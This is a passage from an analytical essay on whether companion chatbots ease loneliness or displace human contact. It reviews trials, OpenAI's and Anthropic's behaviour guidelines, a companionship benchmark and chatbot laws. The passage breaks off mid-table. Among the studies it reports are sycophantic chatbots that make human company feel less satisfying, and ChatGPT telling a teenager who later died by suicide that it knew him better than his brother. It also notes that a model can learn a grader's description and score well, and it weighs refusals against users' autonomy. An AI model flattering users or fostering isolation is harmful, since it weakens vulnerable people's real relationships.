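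People with fewer close ties turned to chatbots for company more often, but there was no clear evidence that they benefited more from it. Someone one standard deviation below average in close ties was about three percentage points more likely to give companionship as their main purpose. If chatbots made up for missing friends, as social compensation implies, using them for companionship should have been more positively associated with well-being among these people than among others. The difference was not significant (the interaction was 0.07).

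The result for heavy use in general is more favourable to chatbots than the researchers suggest. Their interaction between the intensity of use and the number of ties was −0.11. Leaving out the other variables, their equation is:

well-being = 0.25 × intensity + 0.51 × ties − 0.11 × intensity × ties

Intensity and ties are in standard deviations from the average. The table shows predicted well-being, relative to someone average in both, for people one standard deviation above or below average.

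| | Light use | Heavy use | Gain with heavy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few close ties | −0.87 | −0.15 | 0.72 |
| Many close ties | +0.37 | +0.65 | 0.28 |

Heavy use went with higher well-being among people with many ties and, more strongly, among people with few, as social compensation predicts. Zhang and colleagues interpret this pattern as substitution, because the advantage of having many ties is smaller among heavy users (0.80, against 1.24 among light users). They suggest that heavy use may weaken the benefits of human relationships. But the gap is smaller because heavy users with few ties were doing better than light users with few ties, not because heavy users with many ties were doing worse. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that intense use went with poor well-being among people with small networks, the opposite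 of what these coefficients imply.

This is still weak evidence that heavy use helps isolated people. The intensity scale covered emotional connection to the chatbots as well as time spent. Many users also treat Character.AI mainly as a way to make up stories, and people who are enjoying life may be more enthusiastic about their hobbies.

Like Gallup's survey, this one covered a single moment, so it can't establish causes, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Companionship with a chatbot may lower well-being, or unhappy people may seek it out. The favourable result is open to the same doubt, because isolated people who are severely depressed may lack the energy for long role-plays and so appear among the light users. The French experiment and a 12-month follow-up of Character.AI users are better suited to establishing causes.

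Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Their model explained about half the variation in loneliness, and the factors they identified included neuroticism, the size of a person's social network and problematic use. Counting hours may therefore be a poor way for a company to identify users who are in trouble.

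Lonely people seem to have longer conversations with chatbots. De Freitas and colleagues analysed about 3,200 conversations on Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and found that conversations in which users mentioned loneliness lasted 34 minutes on average, compared with 18 for the rest. A company that tried to maximise conversation length could end up favouring whatever appealed to its loneliest users, whether or not it helped them.

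### Evidence of lasting benefit

An older survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024), had more encouraging results. The students were lonelier than typical students but still felt well supported. More of them said Replika had stimulated their contact with people than said it had displaced that contact. Thirty students, about 3%, said it had halted their suicidal thoughts.

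The survey included only people who were using Replika, so it would have missed those who had found it useless or harmful and left. It also relied on users to judge how their social lives would have gone without Replika. But if even a few of the 30 students were right, what Replika did for them matters far more than a small change in average loneliness.

A randomised trial in China suggests that chatbots can bring more than momentary relief from loneliness. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, reports that Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo divided 120 severely lonely students into two groups. One followed a detailed plan for using Replika, while the other had access to counselling and mental health events. The Replika group was less lonely after one, three and five months, and also less anxious about dealing with people.

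Severely lonely students have more room to improve than the students who texted Sam, which could explain the different result. The plan also included psychological assessments and regular reports on the students' emotions, so it resembled a self-help course more than chatting for company. Participants probably knew which treatment the researchers hoped would work, and this can affect how people describe their own loneliness. The trial is a good reason to test structured programmes on larger groups, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when a lonely student talks to Replika every night.

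Older people who live alone may benefit most from conversational AI because they have little human contact to lose. *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults*, a 2025 review, found significant reductions in loneliness in six of nine studies, particularly those using social robots. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older adults living alone. Loneliness, isolation and depression improved in the half who received a care robot, relative to the control group. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults* describes a study in which people aged 75 and over reported less loneliness after using an Amazon voice assistant.

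The randomised evidence is much more limited. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three trials with 190 participants in total. On average, loneliness fell by 0.67 standard deviations, which would be a large effect if it were reliable, but the margin of error ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23. Results also varied widely between the trials, so they don't establish whether these systems make older people less lonely.

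Many of the encouraging results also come from robots that people can see and touch, so a text chatbot on a phone might help less. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* found signs that physical robots may help somewhat more than other conversational systems, perhaps because gaze and movement make them better company.

Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if someone is starving and has nothing else, but shouldn't replace proper meals. In interviews covered by the scoping review, older people in London and Osaka liked the idea of a companion robot but worried that it might replace human contact.

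## Whether chatbots reduce contact with other people

To find out whether chatbots displace human contact, researchers have to measure the contact itself, for example by asking people how many dinners they ate alone last week. They can't infer this from loneliness scores. Only a handful of chatbot studies have measured contact.

The best studies suggest that chatbots displace some contact. In one experiment, French adults who were asked to talk to a chatbot every day ate dinner alone more often. In another, American ChatGPT users who were paid to give up AI for two weeks saw more people. The two experiments have different weaknesses, so together they are stronger evidence than either is alone. The effects are probably small for most people.

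Surveys taken at one moment give conflicting results on whether people who confide in AI see less of others. Bükow (2025), in *Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered*, describes an online survey of nearly 3,300 people in Germany. Those who regularly chatted with AI about current events or everyday life felt lonelier and led more withdrawn lives than those who didn't, especially if they were young or male. The French research centre Crédoc found that people who used AI for emotional support had a more active social life than average, although they still felt lonely. The two countries may differ, or people with busy social lives may have more quarrels to discuss with AI. Neither survey can show how much these people would have seen of others without AI.

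### Adding a daily conversation

The French trial included 12,365 adults. Half were randomly assigned to have a personal conversation with an AI tool of their choice every day for 28 days. Fréget, Reshef and Senik had registered the trial's competing hypotheses in advance.

Fréget and colleagues report that by the end of the study, the people asked to talk to AI were lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the others, and ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, adds that they spent less time in person with friends and family. On average, they still rated the conversations as pleasant.

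The questionnaire asked people how many meals they had eaten alone in the previous seven days. A meal alone is fairly concrete to remember, so this result is harder to dismiss than a change in mood. But someone who has had a gloomy month may remember meals alone more easily.

The direction of these effects is clearer than their importance. In a large trial, a statistically significant effect could be too small for anyone to notice in their own life. By the standard formula, a trial with about 12,000 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. If the number of dinners people eat alone each week had a standard deviation of 2.5, that difference would be one extra dinner alone every eight weeks.

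Some participants presumably skipped many of the conversations. Fréget and colleagues planned to compare everyone they had asked to talk to AI with everyone they had not, regardless of how many conversations each person had. This keeps the two groups alike, but it understates the effect of the conversations. For example, if the first group had personal conversations on 14 more days than the second, the effect of talking every day for 28 days would be about twice the difference between the groups, assuming that each day counts equally.

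Participants kept their own private count of the days, so nobody could check how many conversations took place. The request did change behaviour, since socio-emotional use of AI rose substantially. But the researchers never saw what people wrote, and a typical conversation could have been about a failing marriage or training for a half-marathon.

A larger problem is that the conversations were artificial. People usually turn to a chatbot when something is bothering them, but participants had to find something personal to discuss every day, even when they were in a good mood. Four weeks of this might make anyone notice what was wrong with their life. Writing about the same subjects in a daily diary might have had the same effect, so the trial would have needed a third group doing that to show that the AI was responsible. The trial is therefore good evidence about what happens when people are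 told to confide in AI daily and do so, but weaker evidence about ordinary use.

### Taking AI away

A deactivation experiment tests ordinary use more directly, because it removes the AI use people already have. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked more than thirty AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices.

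These people used AI mainly for practical tasks. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, and a fifth had never used it socially. Only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

The table shows how much more each outcome changed in the 14-day group than in the one-day group.

| Outcome | Difference (SD) | Statistically significant? |
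|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| In-person interaction | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social interactions each day | +0.15 | Yes |
| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 | No |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the experiment | −0.16 | Yes |

People without AI became slightly less lonely and had more contact with others. An increase of 0.18 SD in in-person contact would put the average person above about 57% of the comparison group. The estimates are imprecise. The published figures imply that the increase in in-person contact could be anywhere from roughly 0.03 to 0.34 SD, and the fall in loneliness from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD.

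Giving up AI had no significant effect on mood or general well-being. It did not significantly change working time either, so people do not seem to have found the time for others by working less.

According to the paper's abstract, time spent socialising increased significantly. The average difference over the two weeks was not significant, but the gap between the groups widened significantly, by 0.024 SD a day. One would expect this if people needed time to get used to asking a colleague or arranging to see a friend.

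The main weakness is that everyone knew which group they were in. Someone who was paid $80 to avoid AI for two weeks, and asked every day how many people they had talked to, could easily guess what the researchers were studying. They might have made more effort to see people, or counted brief encounters they would otherwise have forgotten. Giving up ChatGPT might also have started some conversations by giving them something to talk about.

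More people also dropped out of the one-day group, where about 26% failed to complete the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. If those who left the one-day group were the ones whose social lives were going well, the rest would look lonelier than the full group was. Zhao and colleagues obtained similar results after adjusting for measured differences between those who stayed and those who left, but they couldn't adjust for unmeasured ones. On the other hand, 19% of those who finished the 14 days had used AI at some point, which probably made the effect of giving it up look smaller.

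Like the Facebook experiments, this study excluded people who wanted too much money to quit, in this case more than $40 a week. The results may therefore not apply to those who depend on AI most.

Two weeks after the experiment, when people could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was slightly larger than before. Those who had given up AI for 14 days said they were still using it less than the others, but the ChatGPT records that some of them shared showed no significant difference. They may have kept up habits or friendships that they had revived during the experiment. But only 442 of the 625 people answered the follow-up, and with an effect this small, the increase could easily be due to chance.

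### People who use chatbots more

Neither experiment shows what happens over a year. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (a coefficient of −0.17), as did those who used them more for companionship (−0.14) and those more willing to confide in them (−0.15). People who spent more time with others had higher well-being (0.14 to 0.15).

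Zhang and colleagues conclude that the results are consistent with chatbots lowering well-being by displacing human contact. Even if they are right about the cause, the effect would be tiny. Multiplying the link between chatbot use and human contact by the link between human contact and well-being gives a fall in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in intensity of use.

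The year between the surveys also says less about contact than it appears to. The researchers asked about contact only at the second survey, with a single question about the past week. Leaving out the other variables, their equation for it is:

contact at follow-up = d × chatbot use at follow-up

The full version also includes age, gender, relationship status, how long people had been using chatbots and a correction for those who dropped out. It doesn't include how much contact people had a year earlier. A man who lost his job during that year might see fewer people and talk to Character.AI more, even if the chatbot had no effect on his social life. The study is therefore no better than a one-time survey as evidence on the link between chatbots and contact.

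To examine whether timing mattered for the link between chatbot use and well-being, Zhang and colleagues replaced use at follow-up with a mixture of use at the start and use at follow-up. The link stayed negative for every mixture, which they found reassuring, but it weakened as they gave more weight to use at the start. The link would also weaken if unhappiness led people to chatbots, since use a year earlier could not be a response to how they felt later.

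Of the original participants, 63% did not return, many because they had left the website where the researchers had recruited them. Those who returned had started with lower well-being and had used chatbots less intensively than those who dropped out. The researchers also adjusted for this, but losing so many participants may still bias the results.

The study is more informative about how habits develop. A year later, people who had started as heavy users were using chatbots more for companionship and were more willing to confide in them than people who had started as lighter users. However, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots altogether, so a growing attachment is not inevitable.

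In 2025, MIT and OpenAI ran the trial that randomly assigned 981 people topics to discuss with ChatGPT, and whether to text with it or talk to it in a neutral or an engaging voice. People who chose to use ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, and they too socialised less. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign how much time people spent with ChatGPT. People with empty weekends may have had more time to use it, just as they may have had more time for the Internet in Nie's results.

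The assigned conditions do allow causal conclusions. Discussing personal topics made people slightly lonelier than open-ended conversation did. Voice initially seemed to protect people from loneliness and dependence better than text. That advantage shrank among heavy users, but people again chose how much to talk, so this comparison doesn't support a causal conclusion. Since no group went without ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether using it reduced contact with other people.

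### Preferring the chatbot

People might come to prefer a chatbot as a confidant before they start seeing less of their friends. Shi and colleagues looked for this in the same trial. Participants said at the start and end whether they would rather confide in a human or an AI about personal matters.

| Assigned topic | Change in preference for humans | Change in preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
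| Open-ended | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Non-personal | Negligible | Negligible |

Shi and colleagues don't say whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes. If 60% of people preferred humans at the start, a fall of 10.3 percentage points would leave about 50%, while a relative fall of 10.3% would leave about 54%.

If the figures were percentage-point changes in a forced choice between a human and an AI, the loss for humans would equal the gain for AI, and it doesn't. If they were relative changes in such a choice, 53% of the personal-topic group would have preferred humans at the start, compared with 64% of the open-ended group, which is an unlikely gap between random groups of about 330. People therefore probably rated humans and AI separately or had a further option, such as no preference. In that case, the figures could be either percentage-point or relative changes.

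The personal conversations probably caused the shift in preferences. Random assignment should have made the groups alike at the start, and people who discussed non-personal topics hardly changed their preferences. Five minutes a day was enough to produce the shift, even with a version of ChatGPT that nobody had instructed to provide emotional support.

But Shi and colleagues acknowledge that stating a preference for AI is different from choosing it. Some participants may have found ChatGPT better at discussing personal problems than they had expected, and still have turned to a friend or relative first. Preferring AI also doesn't necessarily mean depending on it. People who discussed personal topics tended to become less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT than those who had open-ended conversations.

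How a chatbot responds also affects this preference. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied sycophantic chatbots, which readily affirm whatever the user thinks. In their longest experiment, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, or used no chatbot for the study.

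The sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap between people's inclination to ask AI for advice and their inclination to ask friends and family by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD), compared with the neutral chatbot. It also left people less satisfied with their real social interactions (an average of 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that comparing the chatbot with people made human company seem less satisfying.

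The people using the sycophantic chatbot didn't spend significantly less time with others than those using the other chatbot (−0.03 SD). That is mildly encouraging, but with about 340 people in each group, the trial can't rule out a loss of around 0.18 SD, as large as the increase in face-to-face interaction when people gave up AI. The comparison would also miss any loss of contact that both chatbots caused. And people who enjoy their friends' company slightly less may take longer than the trial's three weeks to start turning down invitations.

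People can also want to talk to a chatbot more even as they enjoy it less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. "Steering" in the title refers to adjusting a model's internal activity, which they did to make some versions seek a relationship with the user and others avoid one.

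In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the advantage fell to 4 points after a month. Over the same period, people became sadder about their conversations ending, especially if they had a relationship-seeking version. People assigned to discuss emotional topics also relied on the AI more than those who discussed politics, and the difference grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Reliance included wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acting on its advice. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health from a month of use.

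There is fairly good evidence that personal conversations make people more inclined to confide in AI, but none of these three studies shows that they then see fewer people.

### Why contact might fall

Lost time probably explains little of the effect in the two main experiments. A brief daily conversation doesn't take long enough to replace a dinner, so the French participants must have eaten alone for other reasons. If lost time were the problem in the American experiment, people who spent more time on AI each day should have gained more from giving it up, but their loneliness did not fall noticeably more than that of lighter users. This evidence is limited because people estimate their own screen time badly and the researchers made this comparison only for loneliness. A few participants did mention having more free time or fewer distractions.

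The American results fit better with the explanation that people redirected questions from AI to other people. When Zhao and colleagues asked people how their social interactions had changed, about 20 of them (7.7% of those who replied) mentioned turning to others for something they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. Similarly, the junior accountant would have to ask someone how to record a lease if she lost her chatbot.

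Twenty people are not many, and 42% of replies described little or no change. But the question didn't ask where people had gone for help, so others may have done the same without mentioning it. Seeking comfort from AI is unlikely to explain the whole effect among people who used it overwhelmingly for practical tasks, unless their few emotional conversations had an unusually large influence.

Loneliness fell more among long-time ChatGPT users who gave it up than among newer users who did the same. The long-time users may have got into the habit of asking AI before asking other people, so giving it up may have brought back more conversations. However, people who signed up early may also differ in other ways, such as being more likely to work from home.

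The evidence on whether chatbots satisfy the need for company is mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Afterwards, those who had used the sycophantic one felt more strongly that they had talked about the situation enough (0.26 SD). They also expected that making a friend, relative or partner understand would take more effort (0.18 SD). Someone who felt this way after telling a chatbot about a quarrel might well not mention it to her sister. But the researchers didn't check whether participants went on to talk to the people close to them.

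The French results fit less well, because people whose need for company had been met should have felt less lonely, but they felt lonelier. Perhaps each conversation brought relief that had worn off by the time of the survey.

Fréget suggests that chatbots might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination. Ibrahim and colleagues tested part of this idea with another 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to a neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other person's side. A month of such conversations could still have an effect, and the neutral chatbot may not have been the best comparison for people whose friends would have told them to apologise.

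Rumination remains a reasonable explanation for the French results. Dwelling on problems every day could have made people more depressed, and depressed people often don't feel like going out. Rumination explains the American results less well, because giving up AI increased contact without significantly improving mood. AI use may therefore have reduced contact for different reasons in the two experiments. Personal conversations with AI may have made some people withdraw, while practical ones may have removed occasions to talk to other people.

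Both experiments measured the net effect of all the routes. Some participants may have rehearsed an apology with a chatbot and then called the person, or calmed down enough to go to dinner. On average, such gains were smaller than the losses.

### How much contact is lost

The displacement hypothesis fits the average user better than the stimulation hypothesis does. In both experiments that compared heavier and lighter AI use, people had less contact with others when they used AI more, and no study that measured contact found that chatbots increased it. This conclusion could still change, because there are only two such experiments and both relied on people's own reports of their social lives.

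A small effect in SD units may not be small in minutes. Suppose the time people spend socialising each day has a standard deviation of two hours. The estimate of 0.13 SD from the American experiment would then mean about 16 more minutes a day, or nearly two hours a week. But the margin of error runs from about 2 minutes less socialising a day to 33 minutes more, and people who knew what the researchers were looking for may have overstated their gains, so the true average could easily be a few minutes.

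Experiments on individuals might also understate the effect of chatbots on a whole office or town, as Olken's study of television in Java suggested. When the junior accountant stops asking her colleague questions, the colleague loses those conversations too. If all her colleagues use AI in the same way, she also loses the questions they used to ask her, so her loss from redirected questions would be about twice as large. In the American experiment, participants gave up AI while the people around them presumably kept using it, so the participants could regain only the conversations that began with their own questions.

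Average results can hide benefits to some people. In the American experiment, 8.8% of the replies described worse or mixed social interactions without AI. Fréget and colleagues planned to compare people who were lonely at the start of the trial with those who were not. That comparison is needed to test whether chatbots help people who already have little contact with others.

The experiments also tested chatbots largely as people already used them. None varied how often the chatbot suggested spending time with someone, so they can't show whether a chatbot that regularly suggested it would still reduce contact with other people.

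## Forms of steering and the rules that ask for it

A chatbot could encourage human contact in many ways, some of which would bother users much more than others. If the woman whose friend has stopped replying is still typing to it at two in the morning, it could ask whether anyone else knows them both. It could also stop her from chatting until the next day, in the hope that she sleeps and then rings her friend.

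The table orders eight forms of steering by how much they interfere with what a user came to do, with an invented sample line for each.

| Form of steering | Sample line |
|---|---|
| Not claiming to replace anyone | "I can help you think about this, but you know her and I don't." |
| Asking about the people in a user's life | "Is there anyone who knows you both and might see what went wrong?" |
| Offering to help with a message or a rehearsal | "Do you want to try out your first sentence on me?" |
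| Suggesting contact | "A call tomorrow might go better than another text tonight." |
| Reminding the user that she is talking to an AI | "You are talking to an AI, not a person." |
| Prompting a break | "You've been chatting for a while. Is this a good time to stop?" |
| Limiting sessions or memory | "You've reached tonight's limit. You can come back tomorrow." |
| Declining companionship | "I can't be your partner, but I can still help with other things." |

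A user would hardly notice if an assistant never claimed to replace anyone, but would more easily recognise the opposite behaviour. Shi and colleagues quote Senate testimony from the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The chatbot had told him that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", but that it had seen everything and was still his friend.

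An assistant can ask about other people in a user's life without telling her what to do. Her answer also helps it avoid bad suggestions. A user who has fallen out with a friend, for example, might have no other friends, or her sister might have taken the friend's side.

Offering to help with a message goes slightly further, since it assumes she might want to send one. Suggesting contact goes further still because the assistant is giving an opinion on how she should run her life.

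The remaining forms make the chatbot less absorbing or less available. They count as steering only if they are meant to lead users back to people, and they may not succeed. A woman who takes a break at one in the morning might go to bed, which would probably do her good, or watch videos. When people gave up social media in the earlier experiments, they spent much of the freed time on things other than friends.

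A model can decline romantic roleplay and still comfort someone after a break-up. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reports that Claude's training discourages romantic or sexual roleplay, and that such roleplay made up less than 0.1% of conversations. That share doesn't show that the training worked, since people who want an AI romantic partner can use other apps.

The order is approximate, because a nightly limit that a user sets for herself may bother her less than an assistant that mentions her friends in every reply.

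### Crisis referrals and refusals

A crisis referral directs someone in danger to people who can help, such as helpline staff. It is steering in the broad sense, but its purpose is to keep the person safe, and it can succeed even if they never tell a friend what happened. Someone planning suicide needs more than a suggestion to call a friend, but the woman with the silent friend might well feel insulted if an assistant gave her a helpline number.

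OpenAI treats self-harm and emotional reliance as separate problems, with separate tests. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a sample reply to a user who believes that aircraft are inserting thoughts into their head. ChatGPT suggests talking to a professional, a doctor, or a trusted friend or relative, gives a crisis line number, and then invites the user to keep talking.

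An assistant can refer someone elsewhere and still continue the conversation, while a refusal withholds help. Referral and refusal often occur together, as when the assistant in the opening example told the woman to talk to someone she trusts and would not discuss the quarrel. A refusal may lead her to another person, but it could equally lead her to another chatbot, and a company might prefer refusals simply because they protect it from blame.

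### What OpenAI asks of ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, mostly through direct instructions to the model. In announcing the version dated 27 October 2025, OpenAI wrote that the update made some longstanding goals more explicit, including that the model should "support and respect users' real-world relationships".

The company had also retrained ChatGPT's default model that month to respond differently to emotional reliance. The company distinguishes healthy use from use that may be harmful, such as when someone shows signs of "exclusive attachment to the model" at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. Under this definition, a man who tells ChatGPT about his day every evening and then has dinner with friends wouldn't count as emotionally reliant, but he might if he cancelled the dinner.

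OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing good and bad replies to such users. It used them to teach the model and track its performance. It says more than 170 clinicians helped with the wider project on sensitive conversations, for example by writing ideal replies and rating the model's.

In the published sample, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT thanks the user, says it is there to add to what people give them, not replace it, and points out that people can surprise and challenge the user. It ends by asking why these conversations feel easier than talking to people.

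The reply therefore combines two of the milder forms of steering, and says directly that the user deserves connection with others. It doesn't suggest contacting anyone in particular, which would be difficult after a single sentence from the user. It also tells the user that ChatGPT is available "anytime", which may be part of why they found it more appealing than people.

OpenAI also added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. The reminders depend on how long someone has been chatting, so they would interrupt a programmer as readily as someone avoiding their friends.

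### How OpenAI graded the replies

OpenAI reported three measures of how well the new model responds to signs of emotional reliance.

| What OpenAI measured | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated grades on over 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 from August 2025 | Acceptable replies rose from 50% to 97% |
| Clinicians' grades of replies to difficult conversations (507 in total) | GPT-4o, an older model | 42% fewer undesired replies |
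| Estimated failures in real conversations | GPT-5 from August 2025 | About 80% fewer |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives the automated scores more exactly, as 0.507 and 0.976, so the failure rate fell from 49.3% to 2.4%, a reduction of about 95%. The clinicians saw a much smaller improvement, but their baseline was a different model, so the two figures can't be used to measure how much the clinicians and the automated grader disagreed.

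There is still a reason to trust the clinicians more. If a company trains and grades a model using its own description of a good reply, the model can score well by learning that description. A reply might mention the value of friendship in the right place and still seem hollow to a clinician.

The clinicians gave the same verdict on replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance 71% to 77% of the time. Two people who each approved half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time. A score of 97% is therefore much better evidence that the model follows OpenAI's guides than that experts would approve of nearly everything it writes.

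OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, so the 50% failure rate in August did not mean that half of ordinary replies were bad. The company also estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in long conversations about self-harm or suicide. It published no equivalent figure for emotional reliance, even though an attachment usually takes many conversations to form.

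All of these grades are for what the model wrote. They can't show whether any user went on to call a friend.

### The trouble with detecting attachment

OpenAI initially estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It warns that such rare conversations are hard to detect, and that a system sensitive enough to find them will also flag some harmless ones.

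A detector can raise many false alarms. If 1,500 users in a million are attached in this way, and a detector finds 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else, it will correctly flag 1,350 users and wrongly flag 9,985.

attached users flagged = 0.90 × 1,500 = 1,350

other users flagged = 0.01 × 998,500 = 9,985

Only about 12% of the flagged users would really be attached. The other 88% would lose very little if every flagged user saw a sentence about the value of friends, but limiting them all to half an hour a day would restrict more than seven people by mistake for every attached user. Unless detectors are far more accurate than this, companies should reserve the more intrusive forms of steering for cases with much stronger evidence, or let users choose them.

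Attachment may also be easier to see over several months than in one message. OpenAI's later work on recognising risks that only become clear over time covers self-harm and harm to others, but not yet emotional reliance.

### The 2026 Model Spec

OpenAI replaced the 2025 Model Spec a year later with a version organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It announced the new version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026.

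None of the five values is specifically about relationships. Encouraging someone to see a friend would fit best under human agency or care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, while care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. What the assistant says also affects the woman's friend, so care could include not assuming that the friend is in the wrong.

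The new version also explains how far a model should go when it predicts that someone will regret a choice. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat what it predicts they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

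Under this passage, the assistant could ask the woman in the quarrel whether she might regret letting another week go by, but it couldn't conclude that she really wants a reconciliation and refuse to talk about anything else. The passage therefore favours questions and suggestions over limits she hasn't agreed to.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training. In it, Askell and Carlsmith judge reliance by whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks Claude for code may be happy never to learn how to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it "cares about the person having other beneficial sources of support".

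The woman might later be glad she had company at one in the morning, but she might feel differently if she had spent three weeks discussing the quarrel with Claude and never rung her friend. Claude has to guess what she would think later, often from a single conversation.

The reliance might also have produced her later view. In the trial with 981 people, daily personal conversations made participants more inclined to confide in AI and less inclined to confide in humans. Someone whose preferences had shifted like this could sincerely endorse her reliance, even if it would have dismayed her a year earlier. The test does not specify whether her earlier or later view should count.

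Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, so that people return because it adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion. They say people commonly regard fostering isolation as corrosive and encouraging genuine connection as a sign of real care. But they warn just as clearly against paternalism, moralising and unsolicited lecturing.

Claude's constitution argues against steering by fixed rule. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when discussing emotions, even when this didn't help the person, Claude might learn more broadly that it cares more about covering itself than about the user. A rule that Claude must always suggest calling a friend would carry the same risk. The argument rests on Anthropic's current understanding of how training generalises, and the constitution presents no experiment on this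 particular rule.

OpenAI's wording in 2025 was more direct about human relationships than Anthropic's, whose "sources of support" could mean friends, a counsellor or a support group. Anthropic also writes that Claude "can" show this concern while giving support, which leaves more to Claude's judgement than OpenAI's graded examples leave to its models. Mowshowitz sees a similar difference in the documents as a whole, with OpenAI relying more on rules of action and Anthropic more on character. Neither company asks its models to withhold comfort until a user has turned to a friend.

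Anthropic's *Usage Policy* includes additional guidelines for businesses that use Claude to build consumer chatbots or products that serve minors. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* reproduces a clause from one version that bars emotional support products from encouraging users to depend on them as a substitute for a mental health care provider, and requires them to have a way to escalate a crisis. The clause protects the therapist's role, but a companion app could comply with it and still take the place of a user's friends.

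### Benchmarks for companionship

The evaluations that OpenAI built with its clinicians are for internal use, so outsiders can't run them on competing models. INTIMA, a benchmark that Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite published in 2025, is open to anyone. It consists of 368 prompts based on 31 behaviours that people show towards AI companions. Each reply counts as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or doing neither. The researchers tested Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4, and all four reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries. Companies have since replaced these models, so the scores are a poor guide to the chatbots people use now.

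Sorting replies in this way is hard because one reply can both reinforce companionship and maintain a boundary. In OpenAI's sample reply, ChatGPT writes that it is glad the user enjoys their conversations and offers to be there at any time, which reinforces companionship. It also writes that it can't replace people, which maintains a boundary. A cold reply would score better on boundaries, but the user might stop reading it.

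A chatbot can also score high for boundaries while doing little to steer users toward other people. For example, it might repeatedly say that it is a language model with no feelings but never ask whether the user has anyone else to talk to.

### What the law requires

Unlike the developers' measures, laws on companion chatbots mostly focus on reminders and breaks. These are more intrusive than a question about a user's friends but less directly about human contact.

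California's governor signed Senate Bill 243 in October 2025. As Shi and colleagues describe it, companies that offer companion chatbots must disclose that the chatbot is an AI when a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must provide protections for vulnerable users. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Companies must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, which must include referring users to crisis services.

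New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. Like California, New York requires a procedure for referring people to crisis services.

China's internet regulator published draft rules on humanlike AI services in December 2025. The draft called for services to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. It also went further than either American law by forbidding companies to design services meant to replace users' social contact.

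| Law or draft | Disclosure that it is an AI | Breaks | Encouragement of ordinary human contact |
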